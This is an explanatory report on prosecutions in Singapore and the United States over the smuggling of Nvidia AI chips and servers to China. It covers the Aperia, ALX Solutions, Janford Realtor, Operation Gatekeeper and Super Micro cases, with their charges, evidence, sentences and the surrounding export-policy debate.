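On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, along with both companies. The companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with Shi's consent, according to a police release reported in CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*. Shi faces one charge for each transaction, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). Prosecutors brought the charges under Singapore's law on the proceeds of crime, though some press reports called them fraud charges.

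The alleged proceeds in this money laundering case are the servers themselves, rather than the usual cash. Prosecutors argue that Aperia International obtained the servers by deceiving its suppliers, which made them benefits of a crime, and that Superphi and NJ Global took them over with reasonable grounds to believe this. Prosecutors can use this theory against the next company in the chain even if nobody there spoke to Dell or Super Micro. They don't have to show that the buyers knew of the fraud, because reasonable grounds are enough. But they must still prove the underlying fraud, so the case against Shi would probably fail if a court found that Aperia International had told its suppliers the truth.

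The transactions may also strengthen the case against Aperia if prosecutors can match the servers it sold to orders in which it claimed to be the end user. Aperia could explain one such sale as a change of plan, for instance because a project had fallen through, but 41 sales in ten months would be much harder to explain that way.

The best available measure of the case's size is 917 servers, a figure that covers only Aperia International's sales to two customers and isn't a count of AI servers smuggled to China. The authorities do not claim that every server held Nvidia chips, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site that summarised the Singaporean coverage. Fakti put the total value at more than US$100 million, an average of more than US$109,000 per server, but the total could include both very expensive AI servers and ordinary ones.

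### What ministers said they did not know

In March 2025, Shanmugam said he did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination. He thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but said this was "the highest I can put it at". He could not give a precise number of servers. When a reporter asked whether any chips had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, he said there was some basis for assuming the servers had left Malaysia, but he did not want to speculate.

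He said Singapore's investigators could see only what happened in Singapore. They had asked the United States for information because the suppliers had links there, and Malaysia because the servers had gone there. The ministry later said that the servers in the wider investigation had passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia without entering the local market. Singapore's companies and customs service would therefore have plenty of paperwork on the servers, but a search of the country's data centres would not have found the machines.

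Some of these gaps remained twenty months later. On 24 November 2026, while answering questions about Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore lacked full information on where the chips had ended up, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. When a reporter asked whether the Americans had helped enough, he replied, "We did ask for some information – not all of it was forthcoming." He also said that the two governments were working on a mechanism for sharing information so that the United States could enforce its own rules. This would not change Singapore's policy on foreign export controls.

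The uncertainty about the servers' destination need not weaken the fraud charges, but it limits what a conviction could show about smuggling. A guilty verdict against Aperia would establish that its executives lied about who would use the servers, and might still leave open whether any restricted chips reached China.

### The defence and the next hearings

Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges, according to a 6 July 2026 statement from their lawyers at the Singapore firm WongPartnership, quoted in The Straits Times. The lawyers said their clients were cooperating fully and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. They said the transactions involved suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere and had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions.

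The lawyers did not spell out their argument, but it seems to be that the defendants were trying to follow complicated rules that kept changing. That could help them contest the allegation of dishonesty, especially if a supplier's forms used American regulatory terms that a Singaporean buyer might misread. It would help less with a plain statement that Aperia would use the servers itself, since a company doesn't need to understand American export law to know whether it already has a buyer.

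The statement speaks only for Wei and those three companies. Lim, Woon, Li and Luxuriate Your Life have separate cases, and so do Shi and his companies. Shi's lawyer asked for an adjournment to take instructions and said that his client was cooperating. Prosecutors asked for bail of S$300,000 and an electronic tag, and the court granted both over the lawyer's objection to the tag. (CNA and The Straits Times describe Shi as a Chinese national, while a short Reuters report called him Singaporean.)

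The latest reported court date for Wei and the Aperia companies was a pre-trial conference scheduled for 14 August 2026. On 13 November, CNA described the cases of all four earlier individual defendants as pending. Shi, Superphi and NJ Global are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

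## August to November 2025: the first United States arrests, in California and Florida

Federal authorities near Los Angeles made the first American arrests over AI chips on 2 August 2025. They arrested a second group in Florida, Alabama and California on 19 November. American prosecutors, unlike their Singaporean counterparts, must prove that the defendants meant the chips to go to China without a licence. The most useful evidence in both cases is therefore about the real customer, such as who paid and what the defendants wrote to each other.

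### ALX Solutions

The California defendants are Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both Chinese nationals and both 28 when agents arrested them. Geng, a lawful permanent resident, lived in Pasadena, and Yang, who had overstayed her visa, lived in nearby El Monte. Prosecutors charged each by complaint with violating the Export Control Reform Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*. Prosecutors announced no charge against the pair's El Monte company, ALX Solutions. According to PC Gamer's *Alleged three-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars*, the company had three people, Geng handled its finances, and Yang was its secretary.

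The complaint covers October 2022 to July 2025 and values the chips at tens of millions of dollars. Geng and Yang allegedly founded ALX shortly after the first general chip rule came out. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the goods included Nvidia H100s, and Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* lists RTX 4090 gaming cards among them. Any 4090s that ALX sent to an ordinary Chinese buyer in its first year were probably lawful exports, because the licence requirement did not yet cover that card.

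Agents reviewed export records, business records and company websites. They identified a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, about one every five or six weeks since the company began. ALX had sent them to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other people's goods and have no use for AI chips themselves, so BIS has long told exporters to be suspicious when a forwarder is listed as the final recipient.

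The companies that supposedly received the goods had not paid for them. ALX received many payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. By then, a sale needed a licence even if a Chinese parent company was paying for chips that its Malaysian subsidiary would use. The U.S. Department of Justice said that neither the defendants nor ALX had ever applied for one.

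ALX bought more than 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024, according to OpenVoiceNews' *Two California-Based Chinese Nationals Charged Over Illegal Export of AI Chips* (2025), and an invoice for $28.4 million listed a company in Singapore as the buyer. A US export control officer then checked on that company. According to press accounts of the complaint, the officer could not confirm that the chips had reached Singapore, and the company did not exist at the address on the invoice.

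If the $28.4 million Super Micro invoice covered only about 200 chips, each would have cost around $140,000, several times the normal price of an H100. The invoice may have covered other equipment or a larger order that Super Micro never completed. This uncertainty affects estimates of the size of the whole case, because the invoice alone could account for most of the "tens of millions of dollars."

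The officer's finding is good evidence that ALX gave Super Micro false information about its customer, but it doesn't show where the chips went. A server that never reached Singapore could be in Shenzhen or a warehouse in California. Investigators needed the payments and messages to connect the sales to China.

Prosecutors described only the December 2024 shipment in any detail. Their wording is muddled, but they seem to mean that ALX labelled the chips as a type that needed no licence for China, when they actually needed one. The U.S. Department of Justice did not explain how it knew this, but somebody probably opened the shipment or compared the label with the supplier's records.

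In the last week of July 2025, agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones. Prosecutors say the phones held messages between Geng and Yang about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade American export law. If the messages are as explicit as prosecutors describe, they would help prove wilfulness.

Prosecutors did not disclose in their announcement what first made the authorities suspect a diversion. It cannot have been the phones, because agents needed grounds for the search before they could seize them. The December 2024 shipment or the check in Singapore could plausibly have raised the suspicion, but agents could also have examined the shipment and made the check after a tip or a bank report.

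### The plea and the sentence in Los Angeles

On 16 January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles federal court to a conspiracy charge over AI chip exports to China worth "tens of millions of dollars", according to *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026), published by the legal news service Law360. On 12 June, a judge in the same federal district sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026).

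These hearings very likely belong to the ALX case, because the district, the offence, the defendant's nationality and the value given in January all match. But Law360's public summaries do not name the defendant or the company, and both Geng and Yang fit the description. It is therefore unclear which of them was sentenced, and whether the other has pleaded guilty, is awaiting trial or has had the charge dropped.

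Which defendant received the June sentence affects how much time was left to serve. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of a sentence, but only if the sentence is longer than a year, which is why judges often add the extra day. With full credit, a sentence of a year and a day comes to about 312 days. At the first hearing in August 2025, the judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang on 12 August. If Yang was the one sentenced and the judge had kept her in custody, she had already spent 314 days there since her arrest, practically the whole term. If Geng was the one sentenced and had been free on bond throughout, nearly the whole term was left to serve.

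The sentence of a year and a day is about 5% of the 20-year maximum for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. It would be about 20% of the five-year maximum under the general federal conspiracy law, which prosecutors can also use. It is unclear from the public summaries which law applied.

The term also looks short relative to the value of the goods. "Tens of millions" means at least $20 million, or about $55,000 of chips for each day in prison. However, the $20 million covers all the goods in the alleged conspiracy. A defendant who kept a small commission gained far less, and a judge may take that into account.

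The federal sentencing guidelines also give the value less weight in export cases than in fraud cases, where the recommended term rises with the loss. The starting range for an export offence depends mainly on the type of control the defendant evaded. For a first offender, it is 63–78 months for evading national security controls and 15–21 months in most other cases. A guilty plea usually reduces these ranges to 46–57 months and 10–16 months, respectively.

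A sentence of a year and a day falls within the lower of the two reduced ranges. BIS formally lists "regional stability" as the reason for the main chip controls, so a defence lawyer could argue that the lower range applies, although BIS plainly adopted the rules to protect national security. The judge may instead have started from the higher range and gone well below it, perhaps because the defendant had cooperated or played a small part. A single sentence with no public account of the judge's reasoning is a poor guide to what later defendants will receive.

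### The real-estate firm in Tampa

In a federal indictment unsealed on 19 November 2025, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor LLC, a company in Tampa, Florida, was a front for buying Nvidia chips and exporting them to China. The company never took part in a real-estate transaction, according to the indictment. Two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Brian Raymond, are US citizens, and the other two, Cham Li and Jing Chen, are Chinese nationals. Chen was in the United States on a student visa.

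*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes the scheme alleged in the indictment. Ho, Chen and Li allegedly found buyers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company, which prosecutors did not name. Ho and others allegedly bought the chips from several American vendors, including Raymond's company in Huntsville, Alabama. The group then allegedly shipped them to Malaysia or Thailand, and from there to China.

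This arrangement differs from the one in California, where the Super Micro invoice listed a foreign customer. A Florida company's purchase of chips from an Alabama distributor is a domestic sale. It needs no export licence and produces no customs record, so the vendor has less reason to ask about China. The first official record appears when the goods leave the country, and in 2024 and 2025 a truthfully declared shipment of A100s to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia didn't need a licence either. The defendants allegedly used false paperwork and fake contracts to make their shipments look like such exports.

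The indictment describes four exports:

| Export | Goods | Outcome, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 400 A100 chips in total | Reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 |
| Third | Ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips | Law enforcement stopped it |
| Fourth | 50 H200 chips, not built into servers | Law enforcement stopped it |

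Some press reports confused these outcomes. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* stated that the group had successfully shipped at least 50 H200s to China. The Justice Department listed the H200 export as incomplete, and its account is more reliable because it comes from the prosecutors.

The government is also asking the court for forfeiture of 50 H200s, which would permanently transfer ownership to the United States. It describes the chips as goods the defendants intended to export unlawfully. The number matches the fourth export, so these are presumably the same chips, and the authorities probably have them or know where they are. The announcement includes no mention of forfeiture of the ten supercomputers or of where agents stopped them.

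### The money and the distributor

Prosecutors gave no value for the chips. The group allegedly received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. If all of that paid for the 400 A100s, it would come to about $9,700 each, close to the usual price implied by Reuters' 2023 report from Shenzhen. Nothing would be left for the ten supercomputers and the H200s, which would probably have cost several million dollars more. Either the Chinese buyers had not yet paid for much of the later equipment, or they sent some of the money in another way.

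Janford allegedly paid Raymond's company about $2 million, according to Maruccia. The indictment describes Raymond as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. Gerut connected the distributor to a company called Bitworks through Raymond's LinkedIn profile. If the allegations are true, they expose a weakness in relying on sellers to screen their customers. A distributor's staff can ask why a realtor wants hundreds of AI chips, but asking does little to prevent smuggling if the owner is involved in it.

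Raymond had also listed himself as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia. Corvex said it had no part in the alleged conduct and that Raymond had been a consultant. It had offered him a job but withdrew the offer.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told reporters that the company had rigorous export controls that extended to sales of older chips on the secondary market. He also said that smuggled chips were a poor basis for a data centre because Nvidia would not support or repair them. The lack of repairs is a real drawback, especially in a large cluster where parts fail regularly. If the indictment is right, it evidently did not deter whoever bought the 400 A100s. That many chips would fill 50 ordinary eight-chip servers, and a buyer could keep some as spares.

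### How the Florida case came to light

When prosecutors announced the Florida case, they did not disclose what first alerted investigators. But in an interview for FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, Gregory Kehoe, the US Attorney in Tampa, asked why a Tampa property firm would be shipping GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand at all.

An analyst searching export declarations for AI chips could have noticed the word "Realtor" in the firm's name. But Kehoe, speaking after the arrests, did not say that the name had started the inquiry. FOX 13 News also reported a phony office address and an attempt to rename the firm, which may mean that someone in the group had also realized the name could draw attention.

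The A100s allegedly got through by January 2025, but law enforcement stopped both later exports. Agents therefore probably learned of the scheme between the second and third exports, or knew earlier but lacked the evidence to step in. The Justice Department did not date the stopped exports, and the alleged conspiracy continued until the month of the arrests, so agents may have watched the group for some time before arresting anyone.

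### The charges and the defendants' status

The four defendants face very different numbers of charges. The table includes the conspiracy counts and adds up the maximum terms.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Export control counts | Smuggling counts | Money laundering counts | Combined maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | Co-owner of Janford; bought chips | 5 | 3 | 10 | 330 years |
| Brian Raymond | Supplied chips through his company | 3 | 1 | 8 | 230 years |
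| Cham Li | Co-owner of Janford; found customers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 70 years |
| Jing Chen | Found customers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 70 years |

Besides the conspiracy charge, prosecutors charged Ho with an export control violation for each of the four exports, Raymond with two violations, and Li and Chen with one each. A jury could therefore find that the scheme existed and still reach different verdicts on the four men.

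Ho, Chen and Raymond first appeared in court on the day of their arrest, and Li was due in court in California the next day. There is no confirmed public report of a plea, trial or sentence for any of them since then, though there may have been one, because federal courts record many pleas and trial dates that prosecutors never announce. The allegations against all four remain unproven on the public evidence.

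## December 2025: Operation Gatekeeper and the first conviction

On 8 December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced that Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, had also led to the arrests of Benlin Yuan in Virginia on 28 November and Fanyue Gong in New York on 3 December.

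Prosecutors accuse Gong and Yuan of conspiring separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and an affiliated technology company in Shenzhen. The Hong Kong company had also sent money to Hsu. Hsu has admitted his crime, but the public evidence against Gong and Yuan consists of sworn statements by federal agents.

### Hsu's dormant company

Hsu, a naturalised US citizen, founded Hao Global in Sugar Land, near Houston, in November 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024, when he began ordering H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He ran the company from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Chinese companies sent him business leads, and he received payments through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to court papers cited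 in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. He claimed to be reselling the chips lawfully to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand.

Hao Global had almost no assets, and a supplier that asked for its accounts or past customers would have found very little, though its ten-year-old registration may have made it look safer than a new company. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the products had to stay in the United States unless he had a licence. That would have given the supplier some reassurance, and it later made it hard for him to claim that he didn't know the rule.

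Hsu's first sale was worth $10.8 million. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips, then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. Because Hsu knew where they were going, the shipment needed a licence for export to China from the start.

On 24 February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. CyberScoop described the goods as baseboards with misclassified shipping information. A baseboard is a circuit board that usually holds eight AI chips, so 32 chips would fill four. It is unclear whether the shipping information prompted the stop or the agents were already watching Hsu.

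The scheme continued after the Atlanta detention. Hao Global arranged to collect more chips from its supplier on 14 March, and the conduct described in the plea papers continued until May, when agents arrested Hsu. He may have treated the loss as a routine customs problem. The agents may also have let him continue while they worked out who was paying him.

### How much Hsu exported

The $160 million of chips that press reports often say Hsu smuggled to China includes chips he failed to export. Several other sums in the case are close to $50 million.

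| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $160.8 million | Chips that Hao Global bought or tried to buy |
| About $53 million | What Hao Global paid its supplier |
| More than $50 million | Wire transfers from China that helped fund the scheme |
| About $50 million | Prosecutors' estimate of the chips that reached China |
| About $100 million | Further chips that Ganjei said law enforcement kept from going overseas |
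| More than $50 million | Nvidia goods and cash that the government seized in the whole operation |

The figures in the first four rows are consistent. Chinese buyers sent a little over $50 million, Hsu spent about that much on chips, and most of those chips were exported. He had not paid for the remaining $108 million or so of the orders, which roughly matches Ganjei's $100 million. Covering Katy News also reported that law enforcement stopped $160 million worth, but that cannot be right if $50 million worth reached China.

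According to the plea agreement, Hsu and others exported or tried to export more than 7,000 chips, which implies an average price of at most $23,000. At that price, the $50 million that got through would have bought roughly 2,200 chips, and the 32 chips in Atlanta were worth about $700,000, less than 0.5% of what Hsu ordered.

The last row covers more than Hsu's chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the whole $50 million as chips in a subheading, but as "Nvidia technologies and cash" in the text below it. Agents took about $30.3 million of equipment from a New Jersey warehouse, and another $663,000 of chips that had passed through Yuan's office. Someone in the network also wired $1 million to an account that the government controlled. If all of this counts towards the total, prosecutors have not itemised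 the remaining $18 million or more.

### The relabelling in New Jersey

Gong, a Chinese citizen, owned a technology company in Brooklyn. In the government's *Criminal Complaint* against him, BIS agent O'Neill (2025) alleges that Gong hired workers to cover the Nvidia labels on baseboards with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand.

Gong allegedly organised the work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". In the early hours of 29 April 2025 he told the group to continue the next day at a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, and said there would be 60 units. That evening a member reported that all 60 were finished. If the units were eight-chip baseboards, as O'Neill believes, the workers had disguised 480 chips. Another member had asked for measurements so that the new labels would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark.

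On 12 May an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and watched two men unpack and relabel baseboards. He asked one of them, in Mandarin, why the labels had to change. The man said it was for "export purposes" but declined to discuss the export problems. The agent returned with a colleague the next day. By then the outer boxes carried labels reading "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan", with new serial numbers and barcodes. The agents removed the equipment that day.

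The false labels matched the false paperwork, so a customs officer who opened a box would have seen goods labeled as the "adapters" listed on the declaration. The labels also made the goods harder to trace, preventing BIS from identifying the part or model of 23 of the baseboards.

Police later arrested the worker who had spoken to the undercover agent, for entering the country illegally, and he gave statements about Gong. He said he had done four or five relabelling jobs, that Gong paid him in cash or by cheque, and that he drove to the sites in Gong's vehicle. He said Gong had never explained the purpose of the work, but the worker suspected a link to export restrictions because he had seen videos about them.

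That leaves Gong some room for a defence. Relabelling goods is not a crime in itself, and the worker's suspicions don't prove what his employer knew. Gong's own messages are stronger evidence, as is his membership of a second chat named after the Hong Kong logistics company and its "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". CyberScoop reported that Gong's company managed the warehouse, but according to O'Neill a separate logistics firm leased it.

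### The million-dollar payment

The owners of the missing equipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it. Fox (2025), another BIS agent, writes in *Criminal Complaint* that a man in the network contacted the undercover agent through an encrypted messaging app and offered $1 million for the goods. He wanted a fictitious invoice to justify the payment. He also insisted that his own people inspect the equipment first, and the undercover agent asked for their names.

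According to Fox, Yuan supplied the inspectors. He is a Canadian citizen who ran a Virginia IT company owned by a larger firm in Beijing. On 21 May a senior employee of the parent company added him to a chat about recovering the equipment, and two days later Yuan posted six names, at least four of them employees of his company. The inspectors had no official role and were there to check that none of the goods were missing before the network paid.

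On 23 May an employee of the Shenzhen company asked Yuan to tell the inspectors not to reveal where the merchandise was going or mention the Chinese end of the business. Yuan replied, "Alright." Some press accounts report that he gave the inspectors this instruction, but the messages in the complaint show only that he agreed to.

The inspectors came on 27 May with an inventory that listed 91 H200 baseboards, the same number BIS later recorded. These boards alone hold 728 chips. The $1 million arrived that day. Three lorries came for the goods the next morning, but BIS agents openly detained everything. A member of the chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

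### The cover story and a second shipment

Over the next ten days, Yuan and his superiors discussed how to get the equipment back from BIS. One proposal was for Yuan's company to pose as the buyer. Another participant explained how to complete the end-user paperwork, which would describe the baseboards as American maintenance stock and the servers as machines for rented computing, with uses such as healthcare and education research.

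A senior employee of the parent company circulated a document listing the weak points in the story. It described a Colorado company in the supposed sales chain as a shell that could not withstand a BIS inquiry, and suggested building a simple website for it. Contracts and invoices were missing, and someone would have to fill them in. The group also had no explanation for 100 H200 cards that belonged to a different owner. Agents had found an invoice in the warehouse for 100 H200s that listed Australia as the destination, so the building may have served more than one group of buyers.

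The government says Yuan directed these discussions. But in the messages Fox quotes, his superiors and people at the logistics company propose most of the false details, and Yuan mostly points out problems. He warned that the dates were wrong and that changing the documents would look obvious. On 28 May he had asked what the logistics company's relationship to the goods was and said they should work out a response "based on the facts". A jury could conclude from these messages that he was being cautious and wanted an honest answer, or that he was advising the others on how to make a lie more convincing.

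A second shipment may be harder for Yuan to explain. In late May his office was storing 85 A100 chips for the same network, and the Shenzhen company wanted an employee there, who was secretly helping the agents, to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones. According to the employee, Yuan accepted that the Nvidia labels would be removed but didn't want the false ones added because they might look suspicious. The employee removed the labels and gave them to the agents.

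Agents followed the 85 chips to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. The pallet now carried labels for "Contactor controllers", and the packing slip named a company in Germany. After the agents visited, the paperwork changed and the chips were booked on a flight to Taiwan. BIS detained them on 6 June and opened all 26 boxes four days later.

### How agents connected the three men

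The two complaints do not name Hsu, but their "Houston Resident-1" matches him in place, dates and conduct. Agents connected him to the others mainly through a warehouse. The chips he arranged to collect on 14 March reached the New York premises of an American logistics firm the next day. In May, the firm's representative told agents that a Chinese logistics company sent the orders and that "engineers" came to test each shipment. He said 14 pallets were waiting at the firm's New Jersey warehouse, with 26 more on the way, and that two engineers were due on 12 May, which is how the undercover agent knew when to be there. The representative had also photographed engineers working on Nvidia baseboards.

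Bank records provided a second connection, showing that the Hong Kong logistics company had sent Hao Global at least $1.5 million directly. The complaints put Hao Global's purchases at $60 million or more, compared with $53 million in the plea papers, perhaps because the higher figure includes goods Hao Global had not yet paid for.

The export filings led to the same company. From 12 March, a New York shipper had declared "adapters" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, an unlikely final user of computer parts, and had left the control category blank. The filings named a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space and listed an employee of the Shenzhen company as the contact. One bill of lading from that March listed the Hong Kong company as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" items. These declarations were already in a government database, but the agents seem to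 have searched for them only in May, once they knew the shipper's name.

Agents probably learned of Yuan through the undercover operation. On 23 May the network gave the undercover agent the names of the six inspectors, and agents identified at least four of them as employees of Yuan's company. The cooperating employee's first recorded report is dated 28 May, the day after the inspection. Fox quotes messages from 17 and 18 May about storing equipment at Yuan's office, but he does not say when agents obtained them. Agents initiated contact with the employee, who was seeking permanent residency in the United States. A defence lawyer would certainly raise this, although Fox states that the employee received no money or leniency for his help.

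### What the undercover agent added

The undercover agent heard a worker connect the relabelling to exports before anyone in the network knew that the government was interested. The worker would probably have said nothing if the agent had shown a badge. Other evidence did not depend on undercover work. An ordinary inspection could have found Nvidia boards under false labels, the export database already contained the false descriptions, and the warehouse representative had seen the engineers at work.

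The paperwork for the seized goods did not identify their real owner, and the companies it named were shells. After the seizure, agents let the network believe it was dealing with a thief, which led it to reveal who would pay for the equipment, who could produce an accurate inventory and who would send staff to collect it. A records request probably could not have produced the same information. However, because Yuan allegedly joined the conspiracy on 21 May, eight days after the seizure, his lawyers can argue that he was responding to a situation the agents had created. The 85 chips in his office are useful to prosecutors partly because the agents played no part in sending them there.

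### The defendants' status

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and to unlawful export activities, in this case giving false information in export filings. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the company faced probation and a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Hsu did not plead guilty to violating the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years. The plea agreement also included a warning that he could lose his citizenship and be deported, according to CyberScoop.

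The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 and let him stay free on bond. The date was unchanged in late January, when the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, updated *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. There is no confirmed public report of the sentence, and the hearing may have moved. If it went ahead, his lawyers could have argued for a lower guideline range using the same "regional stability" argument that the defendant in Los Angeles made.

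Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and Gong faces up to 10 if convicted of conspiring to smuggle goods. Both were in custody in December 2025. Prosecutors normally have 30 days after an arrest to obtain an indictment, though defendants often agree to extend this, so both cases have probably progressed since then. There is no confirmed public report of an indictment, plea or trial for either man, or of a forfeiture order for the equipment.

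### Prosecuting while relaxing the rule

President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China on the same day as the Houston press conference, and the controversy overshadowed the smuggling case, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). The decision also made the prosecutors' language awkward. Ganjei had said that whoever controls chips like the H200 "will control AI technology", and had likened the difference between them and the weaker chips then approved for export to "shooting a bullet and throwing a bullet".

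CyberScoop contrasted the prosecutors' claims with Trump's announcement. One argument is that the government should not license the H200 if it is too dangerous for China to have, and that if it is safe enough to license, smuggling it looks more like a paperwork offence than a threat to national security. Eight Democratic senators made the first part of that argument. They called the H200 "vastly more capable than anything China can make" and objected to the sales, but not to the prosecutions.

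The Justice Department's announcement did not mention the new policy. Trump promised conditions that would protect national security but did not specify them that day. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former National Security Council staffer, defended the prosecutions to CyberScoop. She said the department has to enforce the law as it stood at the time. She also said smuggled chips go to unknown users with no accountability, whereas a government that licenses sales keeps some control over the chips.

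Rostoum's legal point is sound, because Hsu needed a licence and never had one. Her second point explains why a government might license a chip and still prosecute people who smuggle it, but it supports a narrower claim than Ganjei's. Ganjei told reporters that the chips could help design weapons and operate drones, but prosecutors did not say who had received Hsu's chips or what the buyers were doing with them. The security argument in Hsu's case therefore depends on the risk of not knowing who has the chips or how they are used. Trump's decision weakened that argument less than it weakened the claim that China must not have the chips at all.

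## March 2026: the Super Micro server case and the staged inspections

Most of the accused in earlier American cases were outsiders who had to get chips past a supplier. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of the server maker Super Micro, one of the largest suppliers. They accuse him of conspiring with two other men to divert the company's servers to China through a customer in South-East Asia. That customer bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, more than fifteen times what Hsu's company in Houston bought or tried to buy.

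The indictment also describes faked inspections in unusual detail. Prosecutors say the group filled warehouses with non-working replica servers to convince Super Micro's auditors, and later a Commerce Department officer, that the real machines had never left.

One of the three men, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not yet proved their allegations against Liaw or Chang.

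### The three men and Company-1

Liaw, who was 71 when agents arrested him, founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. He left after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Chang was a manager in the company's Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

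Prosecutors referred to the server maker only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro identified itself the same day. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company gave the three men's positions and noted that it was not a defendant.

Prosecutors call the customer Company-1. The fullest official account is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. It says Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 in South-East Asia. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked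 boxes and send them to China.

The American export declaration for the first leg would presumably have listed Super Micro as both sender and recipient, so an analyst looking for odd customers, such as the Florida realtor, would have had little reason to flag it.

Press reports have since linked a Thai firm and Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to the case, and Alibaba has denied the link. Prosecutors named neither company when they announced the charges, and neither is a defendant. If Company-1 is Thai and has no Chinese parent, its promise to keep the servers was the main reason a sale without a licence looked legal.

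The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. The B200 is from a newer, more powerful generation than the other two. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on some shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

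A supplier can test whether a customer is the real end user by asking where it will put the machines. Chang allegedly helped produce false lease agreements to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. He was well placed to do this because a manager at the supplier can find out which documents the compliance staff want to see, whereas Hsu had to guess what would reassure his supplier.

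### Purchases and diversions

The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, and prosecutors have not said that all of it went to China. The only diversion they put a value on took place between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States, about a fifth of the purchases, allegedly went to China.

The total could be much higher than $510 million. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China, but they give a value for only a few weeks of shipments. They may have chosen those weeks because the records were best, or because they were most confident of American jurisdiction over machines assembled in the United States. Still, the charges do not allege that $2.5 billion of servers were smuggled, as headlines have suggested.

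Company-1 made most of its purchases in the later part of the period. According to Gerut, it was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, accounting for $99.7 million of revenue. It must therefore have bought about $2.4 billion of servers in the following 18 months. The Wire China calculated that Company-1 accounted for about 5% of Super Micro's revenue over 2024 and 2025 together.

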